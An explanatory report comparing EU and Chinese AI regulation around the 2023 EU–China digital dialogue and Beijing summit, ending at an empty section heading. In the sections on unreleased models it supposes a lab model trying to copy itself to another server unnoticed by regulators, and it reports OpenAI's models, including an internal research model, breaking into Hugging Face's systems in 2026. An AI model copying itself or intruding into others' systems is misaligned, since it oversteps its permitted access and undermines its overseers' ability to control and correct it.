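# The 2023 EU–China digital dialogue and Beijing summit: what was said about AI regulation and what followed

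## How EU–China digital talks worked, and where they stood in September 2023

The EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue is a meeting on digital policy between a vice-president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a Chinese vice-premier. The first took place by video link in September 2020. Věra Jourová and Zhang Guoqing held the second in Beijing on 18 September 2023, with artificial intelligence on the agenda. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services had been in force for a month. On 7 December 2023, EU leaders met President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang in Beijing for the 24th EU–China summit.

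Jourová wanted the two sides to discuss what she called the "extreme risks" of AI. Officials had in mind dangers ranging from biological hazards and cyberattacks to human extinction, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU digital boss will pitch AI global governing body*, published just before the trip. The main question about both meetings is whether the EU and China later did anything together about those risks. The answer depends partly on what each side's representatives had the authority to agree to, and partly on how reliable the published accounts are.

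### Who speaks for each side

Who speaks for the EU abroad depends on the subject. Under *Provisions on the Institutions*, the part of the Treaty on European Union that divides up these powers, the Commission proposes laws and represents the Union in most fields. The main exception is foreign and security policy, where the President of the European Council and the High Representative, the EU's foreign-policy chief, represent the Union. The European Council, made up of the national heads of state or government, sets political direction but does not legislate. The European Parliament and the Council, a separate body of ministers from the member states, pass the laws. A Commission vice-president visiting Beijing in September 2023 could therefore describe the draft AI Act but could not promise what the final version would contain.

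She also could not sign much. For binding treaties, the Commission negotiates and the Council signs and concludes (Delgado, 2015). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Council v Commission* (2016) that the decision to sign a non-binding text also belongs to the Council. The case concerned an addendum that the Commission signed in 2013 to a memorandum with Switzerland about a Swiss contribution of 45 million francs for Croatia. Everyone involved accepted that the addendum had no legal force. The Commission argued that it had more freedom with non-binding texts, and that it could sign this one because the content matched a position the Council had already taken. The Court reasoned that someone has to check that the finished text still serves the Union's interests, which makes the decision to sign a policy decision for the Council.

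The Council's lawyers read the ruling broadly. In their view, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), ministers must explicitly approve both the opening of negotiations on a non-binding text with a particular country and the signing of the result, even when a single institution or department presents the text as its own. On that reading, even a non-binding EU–China paper on AI risk would have needed the member states' approval before negotiations began and again before it was signed. Jourová did not need such approval to raise a subject, explain a policy, propose an idea or arrange another meeting.

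Member states also deal with China separately. *The EU's agenda on China for the months ahead*, a briefing from MERICS, a German research institute on China, noted that ministers and senior officials from France, Italy, Denmark and Germany were visiting China or hosting Chinese counterparts that autumn.

A vice-premier ranks near the top of the State Council, China's central government, and above its ministries. Zhang was new to the post. According to the State Council, the National People's Congress had endorsed his appointment in March 2023, and he was also a member of the Communist Party's Political Bureau. For digital questions, he would most naturally call on the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which handles the routine talks with the Commission.

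However, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator with the largest role in the country's rules for generative AI, is outside that hierarchy. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a Stanford University study, describes it as a merged party and state body. In 2018 the State Council listed it among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee. The China scholar Rogier Creemers, interviewed for Kuo's *In a League of Its Own* (The Diplomat, 2023), pointed out that it houses the secretariat of a commission that Xi chairs. The Administration also holds its own meetings with foreign partners, on topics including data governance.

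It is hard to know how much freedom this left Zhang because, as DigiChina stresses, the Administration and its parent commission publish little about how they work. As a vice-premier, he could presumably state any position on AI that the leadership had already settled. It seems much less likely that he could take a new position, or instruct the Administration to share its methods with Europeans, without going back to the Party. So neither chair in September 2023 had the authority to conclude an AI agreement on the spot.

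### Summit, vice-premier, officials

The EU and China have more than 70 consultation and dialogue mechanisms, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the European Union*. Only a handful deal with digital policy. In the EEAS's *Digital Policies*, the EU's delegation in Beijing lists the summit, the High-level Digital Dialogue, the official-level ICT (information and communication technology) Dialogue and a Cyber Taskforce that dates from 2012.

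The summit is the highest level of these talks and has been held since 1998. CSIS's *A Muted EU-China Summit* describes a fairly fixed format that runs from bilateral matters through economic, digital and security issues to global ones. In December 2023 the presidents of the European Council and the Commission met Xi first and then Li Qiang. It was the first in-person summit since April 2019; the previous two were virtual. AI has to share time at such a meeting with trade and war, but leaders can give an instruction that lower levels then carry out.

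The High-level Digital Dialogue is one step down. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, and Vice-Premier Liu He chaired the first one on 10 September 2020, joined by three other commissioners and four Chinese vice-ministers. AI was already on the agenda, along with technical standards, product safety, digital taxation and research, according to the European Commission's *EU-China*, published that day. The meeting also prepared for a videoconference four days later between Xi, the EU's leaders and Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. The two sides' accounts of how the dialogue began differ slightly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the decision to create it was made at that videoconference, which took place after the dialogue's first session.

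The ICT Dialogue is where officials with technical knowledge meet. Its first session, on 10 July 2009, covered the future internet, high-performance computing and a new generation of internet addresses. A Chinese vice-minister of science and a Commission director-general chaired it together, according to *1st Meeting of China-EU Information & Communication Technologies Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2009), published by China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The European Commission's *Asia-Pacific* lists the industry ministry as the Chinese partner and credits the dialogue with cooperation on the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection) and a joint declaration on 5G mobile networks. If the EU and China ever compare ways of testing AI models, this dialogue would be an obvious place to start, because the officials who attend could understand each other's test reports.

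In September 2020 the EU and China agreed to continue their exchanges, but according to the Commission, neither the High-level Digital Dialogue nor the ICT Dialogue met again for three years.

At the end of a visit to Beijing on 6 April 2023, Commission President von der Leyen announced that she and her hosts had agreed to resume both the economic and the digital dialogue. She said they should meet "as soon as possible" and "produce tangible results" (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks by President von der Leyen at the press conference*). *Li Qiang Meets with President of the European Commission* (2023), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of her meeting with the premier that morning, reports that Li called for restarting exchanges at all levels and for closer "alignment of standards and rules" on AI, among other fields. It does not mention the digital dialogue by name. That does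 not necessarily mean the two sides disagreed, because the account covers a different conversation from the one in which von der Leyen said she had reached the understanding, which was with Xi, according to Agence Europe's *In Beijing, Ursula von der Leyen stresses imbalanced trade relationship*. The digital dialogue met five months later.

### The political setting

Relations had worsened by then. On 13 September, five days before Jourová and Zhang met, von der Leyen announced an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric vehicles, as TechNode's *China and the EU discuss AI and cross-border data transfers* (2023) reported. Beijing called it a "protectionist act" and warned of damage to economic ties, according to Reuters' *China and EU Hold Talks on AI, Cross-Border Data Flow* (2023). The EU's trade deficit with China had grown from about €155 billion in 2018 to €396 billion in 2022,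 and imports of Chinese electric vehicles had more than doubled in the first seven months of 2023, according to *Relations ahead of the 24th EU-China summit*, Jochheim's (2023) briefing for the European Parliament.

The dispute fitted a wider EU policy called de-risking, which means reducing dependence on China in sensitive sectors without cutting economic ties. In April von der Leyen had said this involved finding new suppliers, screening investments and controlling exports of technology with military uses. In June the national leaders endorsed the policy and named the areas where they still wanted to cooperate with China. Jochheim lists these as climate and biodiversity, health and pandemic preparedness, food security, disaster reduction, debt relief and humanitarian aid. AI is not on the list, so when Jourová went to Beijing to discuss AI risk, she had no recent political instruction that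 singled it out. Russia's war against Ukraine affected the whole relationship. Von der Leyen had said in a speech, covered that spring in DW's *Von der Leyen outlines EU's position on China*, that China's dealings with Moscow would be "a determining factor" in its relations with the EU.

Jourová was also standing in for Vestager, who had taken unpaid leave on 5 September to run for the presidency of the European Investment Bank. Jourová, whose own portfolio was values and transparency, took over Vestager's digital duties. Murphy (2023), in *EU Commission vice president temporarily steps down*, noted that Vestager could return if her bid failed. Jourová therefore went into the meeting after less than two weeks in the role, with no assurance that she would keep it. According to the South China Morning Post, she spent 24 hours in Beijing. Her visit was the first in a series of high-level contacts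 leading up to the December summit. The trade commissioner followed a week later and the High Representative in October.

### How to read a readout

After a diplomatic meeting, each side usually publishes its own account, called a readout, which the other side has not approved. The main readouts of the 18 September 2023 meeting are a European Commission press release and *Chinese vice premier stresses high-level opening up in digital area* (2023), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Each side chooses its verbs with some care, and different verbs imply different commitments.

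The Commission used its weakest phrase for AI, saying that the two sides "exchanged views". This means only that both sides spoke about it, and they may have agreed on everything or on nothing. "Presented" describes only one side's part. The Commission presented developments on the AI Act, but readers don't learn how Zhang's team responded. "Urged" marks a demand that the other side has not met, as when the Commission urged China to ensure a fair business environment in the digital field. It puts the speaker's position on public record without obliging the listener to do anything.

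"Agreed" is the only one of the four words that records a commitment by both sides, and its worth depends on what they agreed to. According to the European Commission, both sides agreed to resume the ICT Dialogue, which an outsider can later check. According to Xinhua, they agreed to foster an "open, inclusive, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for the digital economy, but this came with no date, office or task, so nobody could show that either side had broken it. The 2020 promise to continue exchanges was nearly as vague, and three years passed without another meeting. A commitment is also worth more when both readouts include it. Xinhua mentioned "a series of results" from the September meeting but did not say that the ICT Dialogue was one of them.

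A topic's absence from a readout is poor evidence that nobody raised it. The Commission's press release does not contain the phrase "extreme risks" or mention Xinjiang, the region where a UN report had examined China's treatment of Uyghurs. Yet ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, quoted Jourová on both from her visit. Jochheim adds that she expressed concern about disinformation and cyberattacks linked to the war in Ukraine, which the press release also omits. Officials sometimes fill such gaps anonymously. After the 2020 dialogue, one told the South China Morning Post that Liu He had made "no direct mention" of a new Chinese initiative on data security but had referred to its "spirit".

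If years of readouts from both capitals mention no joint project on AI risk, the most likely explanation is that the two sides never agreed on one. Governments like to show results. When the September meeting produced a plan on the safety of products sold online, the Commission gave it two paragraphs and a quotation, and a joint project on AI risk would have been a bigger success to announce. Secrecy remains possible, particularly for anything close to security.

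### What would count as follow-up

Official follow-up on AI risk could reach any of three levels:

1. **A shared statement.** Both sides put their names to a text, or publish matching sentences, that recognises severe risks from advanced AI.
2. **A dedicated official meeting.** Officials from both sides meet with those risks as a stated subject.
3. **Joint work.** The two sides do something together on a continuing basis, such as exchanging methods for testing models or reports of incidents.

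Statements, meetings and joint work require progressively more of the participants. They need to agree on wording for a statement, and a meeting requires staff who know the subject and have permission to discuss it. Joint work also involves sharing information, which is awkward between parties that are restricting each other's access to technology.

The EU and China have reached every level of this scale on other subjects, despite being on poor terms. The 5G declaration was a shared statement. The Cyber Taskforce is a dedicated meeting, and diplomats held its ninth session in Brussels in March 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the EU Hold the Ninth Meeting of the Cyber Taskforce* (2025). The product-safety plan of September 2023 provides for joint work in the full sense. The Commission and China's customs administration committed to exchanging information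 rapidly on unsafe goods, holding regular workshops and training online sellers in EU rules. A similar plan for unsafe AI models would be close to what the third level requires.

The subject has to match as well as the form. A general conversation about AI policy, or a sentence about AI's promise for growth, qualifies only if severe risks are part of the stated topic. The scale also excludes talks between academics or retired officials, which diplomats call Track 2, and Track 1.5 meetings, where serving officials sit in. They can prepare the ground for governments, but they bind no one.

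## The EU's draft AI Act and China's generative AI rules in 2023

When Jourová and Zhang met in September 2023, China had binding rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The EU had a much broader bill in three versions, one each from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) put the three texts side by side that month, while negotiators were trying to merge them. The AI Act did not yet impose duties on any company, but EU data protection law already applied to chatbots. Italy's regulator had used that law to keep ChatGPT offline in Italy for most of April.

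### From risk tiers to foundation models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, and sorted AI by use. The European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), lists the tiers. The Commission wanted to ban systems that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights, such as social scoring by governments, or toys with voice assistants that encourage children to do dangerous things. The next tier, "high-risk" uses, included exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery, transport infrastructure and parts of policing and border control. Providers of those systems would have to meet requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, and report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authorities supervising the new rules.

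The draft Act put chatbots in a lighter tier. Their users had to know they were dealing with a machine so that they could decide whether to continue, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*. The draft imposed no new duties on spam filters or video games.

Sorting AI systems by use works badly for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't know in advance whether customers will use it to mark exams or write recipes. The Council's version, from December 2022, would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to later legislation. The Parliament's position went further. Members adopted it in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They added predictive policing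 and emotion recognition at work and in schools to the list of bans, and proposed an EU AI Office to coordinate national supervisors.

They also wrote a new Article 28b for "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition as models that are trained on broad data at scale, have general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Providers had the same duties regardless of the model's size, whether it was a modest university model or GPT-4. They had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, control the quality of their training data, test the model with the help of independent experts, and register it in an EU database. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) explained that they had to do all this before putting the model on the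 market or into service, whether they sold it alone, built it into a product or released it as open source. Providers of generative models such as the one behind ChatGPT also had to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Article 28b did not name severe risks, but it could have covered them. Help with making a biological weapon is, on any ordinary reading, a foreseeable risk to health and safety. The closest the text came to addressing loss of control was a requirement that models be suitably predictable and "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them. So in September 2023 Jourová could point to a draft that could address extreme risks to some extent, but it was the Parliament's draft and not yet the EU's position.

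### The autumn dispute and the December agreement

In October the negotiators moved towards a compromise that would put the heaviest duties only on the most powerful models. It nearly collapsed in November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models themselves. In a joint paper they proposed that companies regulate themselves through compulsory codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and how they tested it, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risks come from applications, so the law should regulate those, not the underlying technology. They also had an industrial interest, as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were trying to catch up with much larger American developers.

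The Parliament's negotiators replied that a company building on someone else's model can neither inspect its training data nor retrain it. Putting every duty on that company would burden the party least able to fix problems in the model. This argument seems right, at least for severe risks. If a model can give useful advice on culturing pathogens, it learned to do so in training, and a retailer that uses it for customer service can't do much about that.

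The way out was a two-level scheme in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December. Under it, every provider of a general-purpose AI model had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright and summarise the training content. A smaller group of models with "systemic risk" had further duties. These were models whose capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced ones, and the text presumed this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission expected that threshold to catch GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Their providers had to:

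- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack;
- record and report its energy consumption.

They also had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they would reach it. Open-source developers could be exempt from most of the general duties, but not from any of the extra ones.

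The same text contained the clearest statement about severe risks in either rulebook in 2023. It appeared in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read a law but creates no duty itself. The recital listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Much of the wording follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 published at the end of October. The EU, which takes part in the G7, was therefore adopting language on extreme risks that China, which is not a member, had no part in writing.

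The Act included codes, as France, Germany and Italy had wanted, but as a way to comply with binding duties. A provider that stayed outside an approved code had to prove that it met the duties by other means, and the Commission could write its own rules if no adequate code appeared. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, Risto Uuk presents this history as a success, arguing that the institutions met a large technological change in the middle of negotiations and built a dedicated regime for it. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and lobbied on the Act. His view is fair, though the November dispute shows that the institutions nearly built something much weaker.

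The final negotiating session on the AI Act began on 6 December and ended with a political agreement late on 8 December. EU leaders therefore met Xi and Li on 7 December while the rules for the most powerful models were still unsettled. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### China's Interim Measures, article by article

In July 2023, seven Chinese agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 2 limits the 24-article measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so a bank can give its staff an internal assistant without following these rules. Foreign services are covered if the Chinese public can use them, and Article 20 lets the Cyberspace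 Administration have them blocked if they don't comply.

Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes prosperity, patriotism and friendship. Services must not generate anything the law prohibits, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, damage to the nation's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false or harmful information. The article also includes duties that would be familiar to a European regulator. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination when choosing training data and designing algorithms, respect intellectual property and privacy, and make their services more transparent and reliable.

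Article 9 strengthens these content rules by making the provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever its model generates. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. If users break the law, the provider must also act against them, report them and keep records.

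Articles 7 and 8 cover training. Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and take effective steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data by hand, providers must write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. Article 12 requires labels on generated content such as images and video, under earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and related techniques. Other articles require providers to protect users' data, guard against minors relying too much on the service and set up channels for complaints.

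Article 17 sets out the most demanding procedure. It requires a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Almost any chatbot open to the public fits that description. In practice, the filing worked as permission to launch. Baidu had offered its Ernie Bot to a limited group of testers since March, and opened it to everyone on 31 August 2023, once the authorities had approved it along with several rivals. Article 19 lets regulators inspect a service after launch and demand explanations of its training data and algorithms. Penalties range from warnings to suspension, and other laws impose further penalties.

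These rules were milder than the draft that the Cyberspace Administration had published in April, though they kept its rules on political content. The draft covered the research and development behind services offered to the public as well as the services themselves, and had no clear exemption for work that never reached the public. It required generated content to be true and accurate, and providers to guarantee the quality of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could honestly promise. The July rules instead required providers to take effective measures on both. The agencies also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced banned content, a requirement that providers check users' real identities, and a specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The April draft had required a security assessment and filing for every service offered to the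 public. The July text required them only for services that could influence public opinion, though this made little difference to chatbots. New articles encouraged innovation, and Article 6 encouraged "international exchanges and cooperation" and Chinese participation in writing international rules.

### A public chatbot under both regimes

In autumn 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public in China had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. It also needed lawful training data, labels on the chatbot's images and video, a service agreement with registered users and a complaints system. The Cyberspace Administration checked most of this, and other agencies covered their own fields.

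The AI Act doesn't yet apply in Berlin. Under the 2021 proposal, the company would have had to tell users they were talking to a machine, and a German authority would have checked that it did. The Parliament's version would have added the Article 28b duties. The December agreement separates the duties for the chatbot from those for the model inside it. National authorities supervise the application, while the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the model, including the extra duties that apply if its training passed the 10^25 threshold.

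If a user asks a model how to make a nerve agent, China's rules apply at once. Article 4 forbids content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and Article 14 obliges the provider to stop the output and report it. The provider has no explicit duty to find out beforehand whether the model can give dangerous help with chemistry, although a careful security assessment could include that. The EU's December text focuses more on what the model can do. It obliges the provider of a very large model to look for dangerous abilities and reduce the risk, whatever users ask. It requires much less for a smaller model below the threshold, unless the Commission designates that model as a systemic risk.

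### A powerful model that stays inside the company

The second company trains a model well above the threshold and tests it in its own laboratory. It has no product or outside users. In testing, the model tries to copy itself to another server.

Article 2 of China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI excludes development that isn't offered to the public. Separate trial measures on research ethics, in force from December 2023, require expert review of some AI research, including highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake and models able to mobilise public opinion. A general-purpose model in a laboratory would need expert review only if somebody classified it as research of this kind. The ethics committee would usually belong to the institution doing the research, and outside experts would review its decision.

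The EU drafts had a similar gap. The 2021 proposal applied to systems that companies put on the market or into service. The Parliament excluded AI developed solely for scientific research (recital 2f) and exempted testing before release. Article 28b required providers to manage risks during development, but they did not have to meet this requirement until release. A company that planned to release its model in Europe would therefore have to keep records of its laboratory tests, while a company with no such plans could ignore the article.

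The December compromise narrowed the gap a little. Providers had to notify the Commission once they knew that a model would pass the threshold, so the Commission could learn of a planned European release before it happened. The risks to be assessed also included those arising from development. But it remained unclear how the rules applied to a model with no planned release, even though people worried about loss of control would want a regulator to hear about a model copying itself in a laboratory. In 2023 the company could probably have kept such an event from both Brussels and Beijing without breaking these rules.

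### Where an exchange would have been useful

The EU's draft and China's rules overlapped most on labelling. Both sides wanted people to be able to recognise synthetic images and video, and both needed labels that would survive cropping, compression and reposting. Engineers could have compared methods without settling any political question. A common format would have been useful because content crosses borders, although labelling does little about extreme risks.

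Data quality is a harder subject, even though Chinese and European drafts both required providers to reduce bias and respect intellectual property. Officials could have usefully compared how they check datasets too large for anyone to read. But China's rules require "truth" and "objectivity" from data, and Chinese authorities decide which accounts of history and politics are acceptable. The two sides could share methods for filtering out racist text, but not a list of banned sources.

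Filing requirements would have given the officials documents to compare. Chinese providers file details of their algorithms, the Parliament wanted foundation models registered in a public database, and the December text added notifications to the Commission. The officials could usefully have discussed what a regulator needs to know about a model, particularly in September, when China had just processed filings for its first large chatbots and the EU had processed none. Sharing the filings would have been harder, because Article 19 of the Chinese rules binds inspectors to secrecy about state and commercial secrets, and the EU's text also protects trade secrets. The Cyberspace Administration, which held the Chinese filings, was also not the Commission's partner in the ICT Dialogue.

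Testing was potentially most useful for extreme risks. A Chinese assessor checking whether a chatbot will insult the Communist Party and a European one checking whether it will help with a cyberattack can use many of the same techniques. Both need a large set of questions, a way to disguise forbidden requests, and a limit on how many failures are acceptable. The two sides could have compared techniques and kept their own questions. Such comparisons become harder as the danger increases, because a detailed test of whether a model can design a weapon reveals something about designing weapons, and because each side would learn how capable the other's best models were.

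The aims of the two regimes conflicted most openly over speech and surveillance. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures requires providers to keep out political content that European law protects as free expression. The European Parliament's bans on predictive policing and on live facial recognition in public places, and the proposed ban on social scoring, restricted state power in ways the Interim Measures did not. The EU's heaviest model duties depended on how capable a model was, with computing power as a rough measure, while China's depended on how much a service might influence the public. Each side's strictest rules therefore addressed something that would have worried the other's officials less. That makes a joint rulebook implausible, but narrow technical exchanges on testing and labelling didn't need one.

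### The AI Act in late 2026

The final law kept the December scheme. The threshold is still 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and a provider must give notice within two weeks. A much lower figure, 10^23, helps identify which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines for providers now include loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that providers must assess and reduce.

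Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could also recall a model "in extreme cases". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, which involved OpenAI's agents. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

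The EU has postponed other parts of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028 as the later of the two new deadlines. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legislators explain that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Some dates did not change, including the one for transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Omnibus also bans AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, which the European Commission's *AI Act*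 page lists as the ninth prohibited practice.

| Date | Part of the AI Act that starts to apply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight bans | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | COBALT |
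| December 2026 | Ninth ban | European Commission |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose AI models already on the market before August 2025 | European Commission |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | White & Case |
| 2028 | Remaining postponed high-risk duties | Orrick |

The postponement doesn't affect the rules on severe risks, because they are in the chapter on general-purpose AI models. Whether those rules cover an unreleased model is still unsettled. In its FAQ, the Commission takes the view that a company has placed a model on the market if it uses the model internally for processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines behind that view aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

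Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service in the Union, which it defines to include supplying the system for one's own use. A company whose European staff begin to work with an unreleased system may therefore already be covered. However, the Act exempts systems and models built and used only for scientific research, as well as testing before a system goes into service. Pistillo reads the Act as covering ordinary internal use but not the laboratory tests before it. On that reading, the model that tried to copy itself would still be outside the Act if it had never left the test stage and its developer had no plans to release it.

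In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own report, a model used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house.

### China's rules since 2023

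China has mostly added to the Interim Measures. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services. Labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require visible or audible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in file metadata that identify the provider. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels. The EU's transparency duties also require machine-readable marking, so the two sides are closer on labelling now than they were when Jourová went to Beijing.

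A technical standard published in early 2024 describes how the Chinese security assessment works in practice. Providers inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks under five headings: breaches of socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medicine. Weapons and loss of control are not on that list. Elsewhere, the standard advises providers to pay attention to long-term risks from AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to possible misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it sets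 no test or pass mark for any of these. A national standard on the same subject replaced the 2024 standard in practice from November 2025.

The Cyberspace Administration has also supported a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, which lists loss of human control and help with weapons among AI's risks. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, raising the maximum fines for serious breaches and bringing AI into the law for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for future rules on powerful models but doesn't require developers to test them for dangerous abilities or report the results.

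## The digital dialogue of 18 September 2023: what each side said about AI

Both sides published accounts of the Beijing meeting on the day it took place, and their lists of subjects largely overlap. The European Commission listed platform and data regulation, AI, research and innovation, flows of industrial data, and the safety of products sold online. Xinhua listed digital development and policy, AI, standards for communications technology, data flows, and the safety of non-food products. Only the Commission mentioned that Didier Reynders, its justice commissioner, took part by video message.

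| Subject | European Commission | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Both sides "exchanged views"; the Commission presented the AI Act and stressed human rights | One of the topics of "in-depth discussions"; no content |
| Digital policy | The Commission gave an update on two EU laws for online platforms; China "shared updates" | A topic; no content |
| Technical standards | The Commission repeated its support for global, compatible standards | A topic; no content |
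| Data flows | The Commission conveyed concern about European companies' industrial data | A topic; no content |
| Product safety | Both sides welcomed a signed action plan | A topic; no mention of the plan |
| Business environment | The Commission urged China to ensure fairness and reciprocity | Both sides agreed to foster a fair and non-discriminatory environment; Zhang welcomed foreign companies |
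| De-risking | The Commission explained its policy | Not mentioned |
| ICT Dialogue | Both sides agreed to resume it | Not mentioned |
| Common interests | Not mentioned | Both sides stated that these are broad |

The two accounts don't contradict each other on any fact, but they give very different impressions of the meeting. The Commission wrote mostly about what its own side did and gave China's contribution one sentence. Xinhua reported agreement and goodwill, and no complaints from either side. The accounts also report different remarks by Jourová, though she may well have made both. In Xinhua's, she sees good prospects for cooperation and wants more of it. In the Commission's, she describes "a frank discussion", which in diplomatic language usually means open disagreement.

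The accounts come closest to conflicting on the business environment. The Commission wanted reciprocity, with European companies getting the kind of access in China that Chinese companies have in Europe. Xinhua's phrase about a non-discriminatory environment could equally be a complaint about Europe, since Beijing objects to de-risking. Both sides could therefore accept the phrase without conceding anything.

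### The passage on AI

The Commission's report of the AI discussion is two sentences long. It says that both sides "exchanged views about Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and that the Commission "presented developments" on the AI Act. It adds that, "in the light of recent UN reports", the Commission called for people to use AI ethically and "in full respect of universal human rights".

Only the first sentence covers the Chinese side, and it doesn't report that side's views. The official Polish version, the European Commission's *UE–Chiny* (2023), is a little more definite, stating that both sides "presented their views" on AI. That would mean the Chinese delegation did more than listen, but the wording may just be a translator's choice. The Polish text doesn't report any Chinese views either.

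The second sentence also gives little detail on the AI Act. The most important development in September 2023 was the argument over foundation models, and the Commission did not say whether Jourová raised it. A background note at the end of the press release mentions two other efforts on AI governance, the G7's Hiroshima Process on advanced AI and a discussion started by the UN Secretary-General. The note describes the EU's part in each but not China's.

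The release quotes three commissioners, but English copies circulate without their names, so the best-known quotation is easy to misattribute. It describes the EU and China as having "distinct approaches and systems" for AI, data and other important digital assets. The Polish version and an English summary by IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, both attribute it to Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner. Breton then called the EU "an open continent, but under our terms".

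Breton had joined the first dialogue in 2020, but the Commission named only Jourová and Reynders as its participants in the second. His statement is therefore better evidence of how the Commission wanted Europeans to see the meeting than of what Zhang was told there. Jourová's quotation in the release covers digital policy in general, progress on consumer protection and the need to keep talking where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't mention AI. She told reporters that the two sides' approaches to AI were far apart. She and Breton agreed on that, but she gave it as a reason for dialogue, while he moved on to market access for European companies.

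### What the record shows about China's generative AI rules

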